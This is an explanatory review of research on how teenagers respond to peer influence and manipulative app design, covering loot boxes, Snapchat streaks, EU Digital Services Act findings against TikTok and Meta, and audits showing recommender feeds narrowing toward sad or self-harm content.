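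Teenagers may be worse than adults at considering how reliable an adviser is. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025), people made an estimate, saw a peer's estimate and stated confidence, and could then revise their own estimate. Adolescents aged 12 to 18 combined the information in much the same way as adults, but paid less attention to how sure they or the peer were. This could matter online, where teenagers often have to judge advice from strangers, though nobody has tested it there.

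Peer influence also depends on who the peer is. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* (2026) found that friends swayed adolescents' risky choices slightly more than popular classmates did. Earlier studies disagree on whether popular people have more influence at some ages than others, so this research does not establish an age at which teenagers are especially susceptible to influencers.

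### Is it a deficit?

Tests of cold cognition provide the strongest evidence against treating teenagers as generally incompetent. For *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Scores on memory and verbal fluency rose steeply until about 16 and changed little afterwards. American data on executive function suggest a slightly later age, 18 to 20.

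The same people completed measures that draw on hot cognition, including the peer-influence questionnaire, a gambling task, and choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. Scores rose steadily through the twenties in the sample as a whole, but countries differed far more than they had on the memory tests. In the United States scores levelled off in the twenties, while in Jordan and Kenya they were not significantly related to age. Brain development alone is unlikely to explain these differences, so upbringing and expectations probably contribute.

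Icenogle and colleagues propose one legal age, perhaps 16, for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and another, 18 or older, for decisions in which those things are likely to cloud judgement. Online, the design of an app can determine which age applies. A sixteen-year-old comparing phone contracts at home can decide calmly, but a game that offers an extra life with five seconds left on the clock puts the same teenager under time pressure.

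Critics of the dual-systems account dispute that the imbalance exists. Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017), in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, accept that adolescents seek new and exciting experiences. In an American survey of 1,800 young people, this tendency peaked at about 16 in girls and 19 in boys. But those who seek excitement most tend to have better working memory, so their curiosity is not a failure of control. The teenagers who come to serious harm are more often those who act without thinking. They are a minority, and many of them have poor control from early childhood into adulthood.

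Romer and colleagues also object that the account portrays teenagers as unresponsive to warnings. In American surveys since 1975, adolescents drank less in years when more of them thought drinking was risky (a correlation of −0.83), and the pattern was similar for cigarettes. This comparison between years cannot establish that warnings caused the change, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that information makes no difference.

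Laboratory studies also pose a difficulty for the dual-systems account, which predicts that risk-taking rises from childhood to adolescence. According to the review *Heightened adolescent risk-taking*, adolescents take more risks than adults but no more than children, and they take fewer than children when they are free to decline the gamble. Defenders of the account can reply that real-world risk-taking rises because teenagers have more opportunities for it than children do, but that leaves less of the rise for brain development to explain. The account still seems useful for describing average behavior in emotional situations, but it is a poor guide to how any particular teenager will behave.

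Peers can also be a good influence on teenagers. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, adolescents decided how much money to give to someone else, then saw what a peer had given and could change their own gift. After a selfish example, 46% of those who had given anything reduced their gift. After a fair one, 50% of those who had given less than 5 units increased theirs. The average decrease, 0.89 units, was close to the average increase of 0.95, and younger adolescents were more likely to adjust in both cases.

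Other experiments have also found that younger people are easier to influence. Chierchia, Pi-Sunyer and Blakemore (2020), in *Prosocial Influence and Opportunistic Conformity in Adolescents and Young Adults*, let 220 people aged 11 to 35 revise a charitable donation after learning what others had given, and found that influence fell with age. Earlier research had found that adults copy selfish people more readily than generous ones, but this study found no sign of that in mid-adolescents. In *Age differences in the prosocial influence effect*, people aged 8 to 18 reported more helpful behaviour after seeing others report it, but adults did not. *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* found that, among people aged 11 to 18, other people's answers moved younger participants further towards helping and away from misbehaving than older ones.

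These results seem better explained by teenagers' general openness to other people's example than by a particular attraction to risk. This openness is a problem mainly when someone exploits it, so the motives of whoever sets the example matter a great deal.

### Likes, checking and sensitive ages

In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024), da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues analysed more than 1.6 million Instagram posts by 16,613 people. Their model treats likes, a form of peer approval, as rewards from which users learn whether posting is worthwhile. Adolescents were more sensitive to this feedback than adults. In a separate experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' moods more than adults'. Because one study used real behaviour and the other controlled the feedback people received, together they are the best evidence that teenagers react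 more strongly than adults to feedback that platforms routinely show them. They don't show that likes can change what teenagers believe or buy.

The brain evidence is less direct. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* describes scans of adolescents and young adults using a simulated feed. Both giving and receiving likes coincided with activity in regions that process reward. Most pleasant things activate these regions, so the finding is weak evidence of anything specific to teenagers.

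A 2023 study by Maria Maza and colleagues followed 169 pupils in rural North Carolina for three years from the age of about 12. At the start, the pupils estimated how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Each year, the researchers scanned the pupils' brains as they waited for a friendly or an angry face to appear. According to *Navigating the Algorithm*, brain responses during the wait grew stronger over time in pupils who checked habitually and weaker in those who did not.

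The study does not show that checking changed the pupils' brains. The habitual checkers already responded less strongly than the other pupils at the first scan, and some third factor may have shaped both the pupils' habits and their development. The study also relied on pupils' own estimates of how often they checked, and it covered only three platforms. *Navigating the Algorithm* adds that other studies of screen use and brain development found no effect on how the brain organises its activity.

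Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, looked for ages at which social media use is linked to lower well-being. They used British surveys that followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. Among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19, those who used social media more than usual for them reported lower life satisfaction a year later. At other ages the link was not statistically significant.

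These windows concern harm rather than persuasion, and the effects were small, at most 0.13 of a standard deviation. Participants estimated their own use and rated their satisfaction by answering a single question. The researchers tested 22 combinations of age and sex and found seven significant links, when about one would be expected by chance. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, though any single window might not be. *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* points out that the findings seem to call for different age limits for girls and boys, which would be hard to turn into policy. The window at 19 also suggests that vulnerability does not end at 18.

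### False and conspiratorial content

Whether younger or older people appear more susceptible to false news depends on what researchers measure. In the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, developed by psychologists at Cambridge University, people sort 20 headlines into real and fake. When the polling company YouGov gave the test to about 1,500 American adults in 2023, 11% of those aged 18 to 29 got more than 16 right, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Among the younger group, 36% got ten or fewer right, no better than guessing, compared with 9% of the older group.

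The result is unlikely to be a quirk of one test. In 2024 Mubashir Sultan and colleagues combined data from 31 experiments on 11,561 Americans and found that older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and also more inclined to call any headline false.

Studies of what people share online suggest the opposite. In 2019 the political scientists Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker compared people's survey answers with their Facebook posts from around the 2016 American election. More than nine in ten had shared no articles from websites known for fake news. But those over 65 had shared, on average, nearly seven times as many as those aged 18 to 29, even after the researchers allowed for education and political views.

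Both findings can be true because judging a headline is different from sharing an article. The test presents headlines one at a time and tells people that some are fake, which prompts them to be suspicious. Facebook users get no such prompt, and they may share a story because it supports their side or will interest their friends, without asking whether it is accurate. Older people who follow the news may also score well partly because they recognise the real headlines. An older Facebook user with strongly partisan friends may also see far more false stories than a young one who has left the platform. The psychologists Nadia Brashier and Daniel Schacter argued in 2020 that older people's sharing has less to do with failing memory than with their social goals and inexperience with digital media.

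These studies compare only adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers. One of the few direct comparisons between teenagers and adults is a 2023 American poll by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 60% of 13- to 17-year-olds agreed with at least four conspiratorial statements, compared with 49% of adults. People sometimes agree with poll statements they don't believe, and teenagers may do so more often, so the gap in belief could be smaller.

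### Differences between teenagers of the same age

Age groups can overlap a great deal even when their averages differ. On Steinberg and Monahan's scale, the average 14-year-old and the average 18-year-old were 0.32 points apart, while the standard deviation among 14-year-olds was 0.53. In a randomly chosen pair of one 14-year-old and one 18-year-old, the younger would report more resistance to peers about one time in three. Romer and colleagues report the same for working memory. In a large brain-imaging study of people aged 8 to 22, individuals differed from one another much more than age groups did.

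Self-control and the company a teenager keeps both seem to matter, and weak resistance to influence does the most harm when someone is exerting pressure. Among young offenders whose closest friends were in their twenties, aggressive behaviour rose 33% more over six months in those with below-average resistance to peers than in those with above-average resistance.

Anxiety may lower a teenager's resistance. In the same group, those who worried about what others thought of them scored a little lower on resistance (a correlation of −0.14). In 2006 the psychologists Geoffrey Cohen and Mitchell Prinstein put 43 American boys aged 16 and 17 in what looked like an online chat with other students, who endorsed aggressive and risky behaviour. Boys without social anxiety went along only with students who seemed popular, while socially anxious boys went along with the students whether or not they seemed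 popular. The sample was small and all white, but few other experiments show so directly that a personal trait can determine who influences a teenager.

The age comparisons provide almost no information about neurodivergent teenagers, because researchers tend to leave them out. Knoll and colleagues excluded visitors who reported autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia or depression. These conditions may not all make people easier to influence. In a small British experiment in 2014, 15 autistic children were much less likely than 15 non-autistic children to repeat a wrong answer that they believed most people had given. Autistic children might still find it harder to spot a hidden motive, which is a different skill. Impulsiveness is common in ADHD, and Romer and colleagues' findings suggest that teenagers who act without thinking are at more risk than others, though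 the researchers didn't test persuasion directly.

The effect of family support is also hard to isolate. Children whose parents are warm and firm tend to report more resistance to peer pressure. Steinberg and Monahan suggest this may be because these children are more mature, misbehave less, or are more likely to give the answer that adults want to hear.

Loneliness probably weakens teenagers' motivation to resist influence, since a lonely teenager has more to lose by rejecting someone friendly. Few experiments have tested this by comparing lonely teenagers with others, and much of the recent evidence concerns companion chatbots. Unhappiness can also increase exposure to online content. In the British surveys, people whose life satisfaction fell below their usual level reported slightly more social media use a year later, at every age from 10 to 21.

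## How do apps, games and platforms steer young users?

Whether a teenager gives in to an influence depends partly on when it arrives, and app makers choose the timing on a phone. They decide when a timer starts, whose reactions appear on screen and how easy it is to leave. Researchers use the terms manipulative design and dark patterns for interface features that steer users against their own interests. Regulators call features addictive design if they encourage compulsive use, as infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks may do.

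Each of these features interferes with at least one of the steps in resisting manipulation described earlier, from noticing the attempt to wanting to refuse. The ages suggested here are inferences from research on the abilities those steps require, because studies of app features mostly record which features exist rather than whom they affect.

### Six ways to steer a user

Some features are disguised so that children don't notice they are being steered. *Playful but Persuasive* (Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025) describes a gift icon in children's games that opens an advertisement when tapped. Preschoolers are probably the easiest to fool, but the experiments with advergames showed that disguise also works on older children.

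Some games pressure players openly. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022) examined the game *Miraculous*, in which the plea "Save me!" appears with four seconds left. That is too little time for players to remember what they know or to calm down. Teenagers are likely to feel this pressure, since they seem to reason less well when rushed and excited than when calm. Young children may also not realise that the deadline is invented.

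Apps can also pressure children by making them feel guilty, which weakens their wish to resist. When a player declines the next level in *My Talking Tom 2*, the cartoon cat asks, "Do you want to give up?" A four-year-old who is fond of Tom may keep playing to please him, while older children are more likely to find him annoying.

Obstruction matters only once the child has decided to stop or refuse. After each race in *Race Master*, the only way to leave the screen is a button for the next level. Another game in the study has no "X" to close it, so the player has to go through the settings to return to the home screen. This is hardest for preschoolers, who cannot read and may not know what a settings icon means.

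Variable rewards, which come unpredictably, make it harder to stop because the next attempt could always win. A prize after every tenth attempt, by contrast, would give a player an obvious time to stop. Loot boxes, packs of game items whose contents the buyer sees only after paying, offer variable rewards, and so do likes, which arrive in unpredictable numbers. Teenagers are probably the most responsive because they are sensitive to rewards, and to likes in particular.

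Streaks create a social obligation, and they act mainly on young teenagers who do not want to let a friend down.

Infinite scroll and autoplay remove stopping points. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. The end of a page or an episode gives people a moment to ask whether they want to go on. Without it, nothing prompts them to use the self-control they have. This affects adults too, but children under 12 depend more on prompts to recall what they know.

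### Loot boxes and in-app purchases

Suppose a game sells loot boxes for €2 each, and each box has a 1% chance of containing a particular costume. A player will need 100 boxes on average, costing €200, and 37% of players who buy 100 boxes will still not have it. Few ten-year-olds could work this out, even if the game published the odds.

Many games also make prices hard to see by charging in gems or coins that players must first buy in bundles. Krahl and colleagues found that 60% of the games they studied used an invented currency or some other obstacle to comparing prices. Other games make progress without payment so slow and repetitive that buying a shortcut becomes attractive.

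Preschoolers rarely have money, so some apps press them to ask their parents to pay. The narrator of *ABC Animals* tells children that they can play with the animals "for a tiny fee" and should ask their parents. Sometimes parents learn of a purchase only after it is made. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to American customers whose children had made in-app purchases without parental consent.

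A loot box resembles a slot machine in that people pay for a chance at something, though the resemblance alone does not establish that loot boxes harm children. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed banning paid loot boxes for under-18s. The proposal would also prohibit games from selling minors an advantage or faster progress, keep in-game currencies off for minors unless a parent approved, and let every player see what an item costs in real money (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

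### How common the features are

The best evidence on small children comes from Radesky and colleagues, because they chose apps from children's own usage records. They collected these records from 160 American children aged 3 to 5 who had their own phone or tablet, and selected up to three of each child's most-used apps, 133 in all. Two trained adults played each app for 10 to 15 minutes and checked it for 11 manipulative features. About 80% of the apps had at least one, and 158 of the 160 children had at least one such app among their most-used. The most common features were lures, such as prizes or flashing buttons that appear as the player makes a decision, and obstacles to moving around the app.

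| Feature | Apps using it to prolong play | Apps using it to encourage purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a character | 25% | 19% |
| Time pressure | 17% | 11% |
| Obstructed navigation | 46% | 37% |
| Lures | 45% | 46% |

Free apps had a median of three manipulative features and paid apps had one. Children whose parents had no four-year college degree played apps with slightly more of these features, a median of 3.7 per app compared with 3.0 for other children. The families were volunteers, so that gap may not hold in general. Radesky and colleagues also point out that studying only the longest-used apps may exaggerate how common the features are in children's apps overall.

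Krahl and colleagues tested 20 free games that a careful parent might choose. All came from the children's section of Google's app store in German-speaking countries, had at least 50 million downloads and carried a "Teacher Approved" badge. Two researchers played each game for an hour, imitating a four-year-old by tapping whatever stood out and accepting every offer. All 20 games had manipulative features, with a median of 5.5 different ones per game. Google's reviewers consider whether an app suits the child's age and whether its advertising is acceptable, but their review does not explicitly cover manipulative design.

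In 40 hours of play, the researchers counted 500 advertisements, or one about every five minutes, and could not skip about 72% of them. One game showed 108 and two showed none. The total was higher because the researchers accepted every offer to watch an advertisement for a reward, which accounted for 190 of the 500. Without those, one still appeared about every eight minutes. The pressure also tended to increase the longer the researchers played, so a parent who tries a game for ten minutes may miss much of it.

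The German study by Krahl and colleagues found a median of 5.5 features per app, up from two in the American study by Radesky and colleagues. But Krahl and colleagues played for much longer and used a list of 25 features rather than 11, so the rise does not mean that games became more manipulative.

A study quoted by the website Deceptive Patterns found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers, so the counts don't show that children meet more manipulative design than adults do. Small children are more likely to differ from adults in how susceptible they are to it. Neither app study measured this, because adults did all the playing. The two samples also leave out most of what teenagers use.

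### A worked example: the Snapchat streak

Snapchat users send each other photos and short videos called snaps. When two friends have each sent the other a snap on several days in a row, a small flame appears next to the friend's name with a count of the consecutive days. If either friend misses a day, both lose the count. SOMI's *Why Can’t We Put Our Phones Down?* describes a hypothetical 13-year-old who wakes up, sees the number 212 beside a best friend's name, sends a quick photo and goes back to sleep.

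A Snapchat streak counts the consecutive days on which two friends send each other snaps, whatever the snaps show, so a blurred picture of a pillow is enough to keep it going. The longer the streak, the harder it is to give up. A user who forgets on day 3 loses three days, but one who forgets on day 212 loses seven months, although the snaps are no more interesting by then. Stopping also ends the friend's streak, and the friend may take it as a slight. Thirteen-year-olds are poorly placed to resist this pressure, because resistance to peers is still low in the early teens.

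A streak puts pressure on users openly. The 13-year-old knows what the flame means and may well think it silly. So a streak, like the weeping mascot described earlier, could count as manipulation only under definitions that include open pressure. Teaching children to recognise the tactic is unlikely to help much, because recognising it does not change what the friend will think.

A 212-day Snapchat streak takes at least 424 snaps and brings two people back to the app every day. Radesky and colleagues note that the industry usually judges apps by how long and how often people use them. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, earns most of its money from advertising, so it has a direct interest in frequent visits. Only Snap's own data could show how much of that use would disappear without streaks. The example from SOMI, a Dutch non-profit that organises mass legal claims, is an illustration and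 doesn't show how many teenagers feel bound by streaks and how many just enjoy the game.

### The European Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. The European Commission argues that TikTok and Meta did not assess these risks properly or do enough about them. Under the Act, it does not have to prove that infinite scroll made anybody ill.

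The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system as features of that design. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", which research shows may lead to compulsive behaviour. It also preliminarily found that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools, and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system.

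The European Commission's case against Meta covers the same four features on Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (10 July 2026) adds that Meta ignored how its optimisation of formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission also found that teenagers could easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta switches on for them by default. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system less geared to engagement.

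In both cases the Commission relied on the company's risk reports, internal data and replies to questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The press releases describe this evidence but don't reproduce it, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong it is. Late-night use, for instance, is a reasonable warning sign, but teenagers might also stay up because they like the videos.

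TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). But its own 2025 risk assessment recognised that recommender systems may contribute to extended use, which makes "entirely" hard to sustain (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A Meta spokesperson said that the findings did not accurately reflect the significant steps Meta had taken to protect teenagers (statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). Outside the companies, a commentator in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and its purpose largely strategic and symbolic.

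Both findings are preliminary. Meta may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission can fine the company if it confirms its view. The Commission has since issued more preliminary findings against TikTok, on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" of similar videos in November. Isola's account of 9 November mentions no final decision against TikTok.

### Is this just good design?

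Companies can fairly reply that people like many of these features. Autoplay saves a tap, a streak is a game between friends, and cute faces were common on toys long before smartphones. The prevalence counts probably include some harmless features. Radesky and colleagues counted stickers and trophies as lures if they appeared at a decision point, and Krahl and colleagues counted a pet-shop icon that blows kisses as emotional manipulation, though many parents would see nothing wrong with either.

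Heavy use of a feature does not show that people like it. Hiding a game's exit will lengthen sessions whether or not children enjoy the extra minutes. Design can also lead people to accept an offer without making it any better. Krahl and colleagues cite experiments by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz in which manipulative designs more than doubled, and sometimes nearly quadrupled, the share of adults who signed up for services they did not want. They also cite a study of children aged 7 to 14, which found that the children often recognised deceptive design and that recognising it made them feel more harmed by it.

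Developers can make children's apps without most of these features. Radesky and colleagues found that autoplay was the only one used in apps from PBS KIDS, an American non-profit. But PBS KIDS does not depend on income from in-app purchases. Steininger (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the games industry protested the EU proposal because it would regulate the core of the free-to-play business. If that is right, some free games might have to start charging, which would affect poorer families most because they rely more on free apps.

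The industry's reply is much stronger for some features than for others. Nobody prefers an exit that is hard to find or a gift that turns out to be an advertisement. Autoplay and infinite scroll are convenient, and it is sensible to leave them off for minors but make them easy to switch on. This is close to what the Commission wants from Meta. The number of teenagers who switched them on would still be a poor measure of how many like them, because people tend to keep default settings.

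## What do recommendation algorithms show young users?

Infinite scroll and autoplay keep the videos coming, and a recommender system chooses them. On TikTok, most viewing happens in the "For You" feed, which shows videos mainly from strangers. Critics worry about "rabbit holes", in which a feed narrows to one subject, sometimes a distressing one, because the user keeps watching it. Tests with invented accounts have shown fairly clearly that this can happen. It is much harder to find out how often it happens to real teenagers, or how much of the material they would have looked for anyway, because the companies hold most of the data.

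### How ranking by engagement works

A feed ranked by engagement follows the loop described earlier. The software predicts how a user will respond to each video from signals such as how long she watched other videos, ranks the videos by that prediction, and uses her reactions as new signals.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a feed can shift toward the videos a user watches longest. Suppose a feed plays a teenager 100 videos per round, and 5 of them are sad. She watches each sad video for 15 seconds and each of the others for 10, so her relative response to sad videos is 1.5. The sad videos take up 75 of her 1,025 seconds, or 7.3%. If the software fills the next round in proportion to viewing time, 7.3% of that round will be sad, up from 5%.

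Each round multiplies the odds of a sad video (the sad share divided by the share of everything else) by 1.5. The odds start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. After five rounds they are 0.053 × 1.5⁵, or 0.40, so sad videos make up 29% of the feed. After ten rounds the odds are about 3, and sad videos make up 75%.

| Relative response to sad videos | At the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
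| 1.5 | 5% | 29% | 75% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 2% | under 1% |

A second teenager, who watches sad videos for 11 seconds instead of 15, has a relative response of 1.1. After ten rounds, this four-second difference leaves her with about a sixth as many sad videos in her feed as the first teenager. The same loop removes whatever a user tends to skip, which is why many people find these feeds pleasant.

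Real feeds are more complicated. People get bored, systems mix in unfamiliar videos to learn more about the user, and a company can limit how many similar videos appear in a row. TikTok says it sets such limits, and calls the technique dispersion.

The software also cannot easily detect why somebody kept watching. A girl may watch a video about extreme dieting to the end because it appeals to her or because it upsets her. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the European Commission's objection that TikTok's system treats repeated watching of such videos as a positive sign of interest. A 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder told Amnesty International that when a video caught his attention, he was shown more like it, even if he had not liked it.

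Amnesty commissioned a poll in late 2024 of 1,000 people in France aged 13 to 25, and almost half didn't know that platforms use their personal data and interests to choose content for them. Among those aged 13 to 15, 64% didn't know. The influence is hidden from these teenagers in a way that matters for manipulation, because a person who thinks everyone sees roughly the same videos has no reason to ask why hers are so sad.

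### Tests with invented accounts

Outside researchers cannot inspect the ranking software, so they mostly study feeds through sock-puppet audits, in which they run invented accounts and record what the platform shows those accounts.

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used 40 automated TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds, 20 in the United States and 20 in Kenya, though its analysis included only 11 of the Kenyan accounts. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days. The accounts followed four scripts, rewatching videos with particular words or hashtags and skipping the rest to show different levels of interest in mental health.

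After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were related to the topic and, in Amnesty's judgement, potentially harmful. That was roughly ten times the volume shown to accounts without that interest. Reviewers checked 540 of the videos by hand and found that the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth.

If an hour counts as one round of the toy example, that rise corresponds to a relative response of only about 1.16, which is low for accounts that rewatched everything on the topic. TikTok's safeguards may have slowed the loop. The scripts were also crude, and Amnesty thinks the rise would be faster for a person, who can recognise a relevant video without a hashtag.

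Its manual tests support this. A researcher scrolling as a 13-year-old in the Philippines found that, from the twelfth minute onward, 58% of posts concerned anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide. An American account reached its twentieth video in less than three minutes, and from that video onward 57% were about mental health struggles. The Kenyan feed changed most slowly, but after 20 minutes the share of such videos was 72%.

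Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the exercise in France in July and August 2025. A researcher ran three accounts registered as 13-year-olds, two as girls and one as a boy, for three to four hours each, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. All three accounts received sad videos in the first five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. Within 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video in the feeds was about mental health, and up to half of these were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did in under three hours.

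In the third or fourth hour, both girls' accounts, but not the boy's, received videos that mentioned or hinted at methods of suicide. The test used only one boy's account, so the difference could easily be chance. Amnesty also looked only for sadness, so the test does not show whether boys' feeds narrow towards other subjects, such as misogyny or bodybuilding.

The researchers then tried to measure the system's response more exactly. They replayed the first part of one manual account's viewing history on new accounts, playing each video for the same length of time. After a 30-minute wait, they collected the next 201 or more recommendations without watching or skipping any, so that collecting them would not alter the feed. They tested five lengths of history, from about 150 videos to about 390, with two accounts for each.

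When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the replayed history, almost 13% of the next recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, the share of sad recommendations was 16%. Watching videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more of them, but the effect was weaker. Depressive and self-harm videos together never made up more than 21.4% of the recommendations, far less than in the manual test. Amnesty suggests two possible reasons: some of the original videos had disappeared from TikTok by then, and a real phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did.

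Other campaigners have reached similar conclusions. Lisa Dittmer, who describes Amnesty's research as her own organisation's, reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) that the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, found risks to children on TikTok increasing between 2023 and 2025. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* reports that a test of Instagram with the youth coalition Design It For Us found that the default protections on teenagers' accounts do not always work as Meta promises. All these groups want tighter regulation, which is a reason to look closely at their methods but not to dismiss their measurements.

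### Are the tests fair?

TikTok rejected Amnesty's 2025 method, saying it produces a predetermined outcome, according to Particle News' *Amnesty France files DSA complaint*. The objection has some merit, because few teenagers watch every sad video twice and skip all the others. In the toy example, that behavior would be a relative response far above 1.5, and any feed that learns from viewing would narrow quickly in response.

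But the outcome was not entirely predetermined, because TikTok had told European regulators that it had measures to prevent concentrated content on subjects including sadness, loneliness and weight loss. If those measures worked well, even an account following an extreme script should have triggered them. Amnesty found no sign that anything interrupted the stream of such content. The manual test is therefore good evidence of how the safeguards handle extreme use, though it is poor evidence of what an ordinary 13-year-old sees.

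The scripts also understate some things. Many real users like, comment on, save or repost videos and follow other accounts, but the replayed accounts did none of this. TikTok's data exports were missing 10 to 15% of the videos the accounts had played.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the script. Algorithmic amplification means that a system shows some content more than a stated baseline would, and auditors have used several baselines. Amnesty's 2023 figure of ten times compares interested accounts with uninterested ones, so it shows that the feed adapts to the user, which TikTok would not dispute. The 2025 test compares recommendations with the replayed history, which is closer to the real question of whether the feed recommends more sad content than the user's history contained.

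Even there, the answer depends on whether one counts videos or viewing time. The original account watched sad videos twice and skipped much of the rest, so those videos probably took up much more than 4.9% of its viewing time. Measured by time, the feed may have matched the account's apparent taste without exaggerating it. A third baseline, a chronological feed from accounts the user follows, would show what a teenager sees without ranking, but an invented account that follows nobody has no such feed.

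In Amnesty's automated test, the sad videos had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones, and the self-harm videos had fewer views, comments and likes. A feed that showed everyone the most popular videos would have been less likely to pick them, so personalisation probably brought these accounts material that would otherwise rarely have reached them.

Auditors also have to judge what counts as harmful. Amnesty coded as depressive a video that said strong people cry at night and smile during the day. That video would comfort some teenagers and might deepen a bad mood in others. Two careful coders could disagree about a large share of such videos. In 2025 Amnesty counted a video as sad only if its reviewers agreed, so by its own definition its percentages are more likely to be too low than too high.

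Finally, the samples are small. Amnesty's 2025 automated test used 12 accounts, which Amnesty acknowledges is few. Amnesty calculated its margins of error as if the 402 recommendations behind each figure were independent, but they came from only two accounts, and videos recommended to the same account tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What real teenagers see

Records of real teenagers' viewing avoid most of these problems. Researchers can ask users to donate these records, or a company can study its own users. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who works with donated data, argues in Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?* that researchers need far better access to platforms' data to learn why social media harms some young people and not others.

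The most detailed public records concern teenagers who died. At the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, investigators found that roughly 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she had viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. The coroner concluded that social media had contributed to her death. A Meta spokesperson told the inquest that it was important to let people with suicidal thoughts express themselves.

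Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his final two weeks, about 540 a day. According to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report on the confidential review, 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. This real user's share was higher than Amnesty's replayed accounts ever reached. But investigators examined these feeds because the teenagers had died, so they don't show what is typical.

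Meta's research on Instagram covers a much broader group. Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document in which Meta's researchers compared teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies with those who did not. Duan Zhiheng (段智恆) gives the figures in a summary of the Reuters story for the Taiwanese news site Anue. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then sampled the posts they saw over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% among the others. These 223 also saw almost twice as much material that Meta classes as adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering, and it made up 27% of what they saw.

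The study's advantage over the audits is that it used real teenagers and their real feeds. However, its category includes posts with a prominent display of chest, buttocks or thighs, so it probably covers some ordinary beach or fitness pictures. The researchers also stressed that they had found only a correlation. Unhappy teenagers may search for such posts, the posts may make them unhappy, or the feed may respond when they look at the posts slightly longer. In the toy example, a relative response of 1.5 would produce a gap of this size in three rounds, so the teenagers would not have needed to search for the posts. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making Instagram safer.

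Neither the audits nor the Meta survey separates what users seek from what the system adds. In the French poll, 69% of the young people questioned had tried to avoid harmful content, but only about one in five said they had succeeded. This suggests that feeds don't just supply what people want, though self-reports of viewing are often unreliable.

A much better method is to give similar users different versions of the ranking software and compare what they see. TikTok did this in 2021, when it changed its algorithm to stop harmful content from flooding people's feeds but kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. Bloomberg reported that the company wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less. Nasca was one of the users kept on the old version. TikTok's review said that its prevention measures "did not take effect on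 this user by design".

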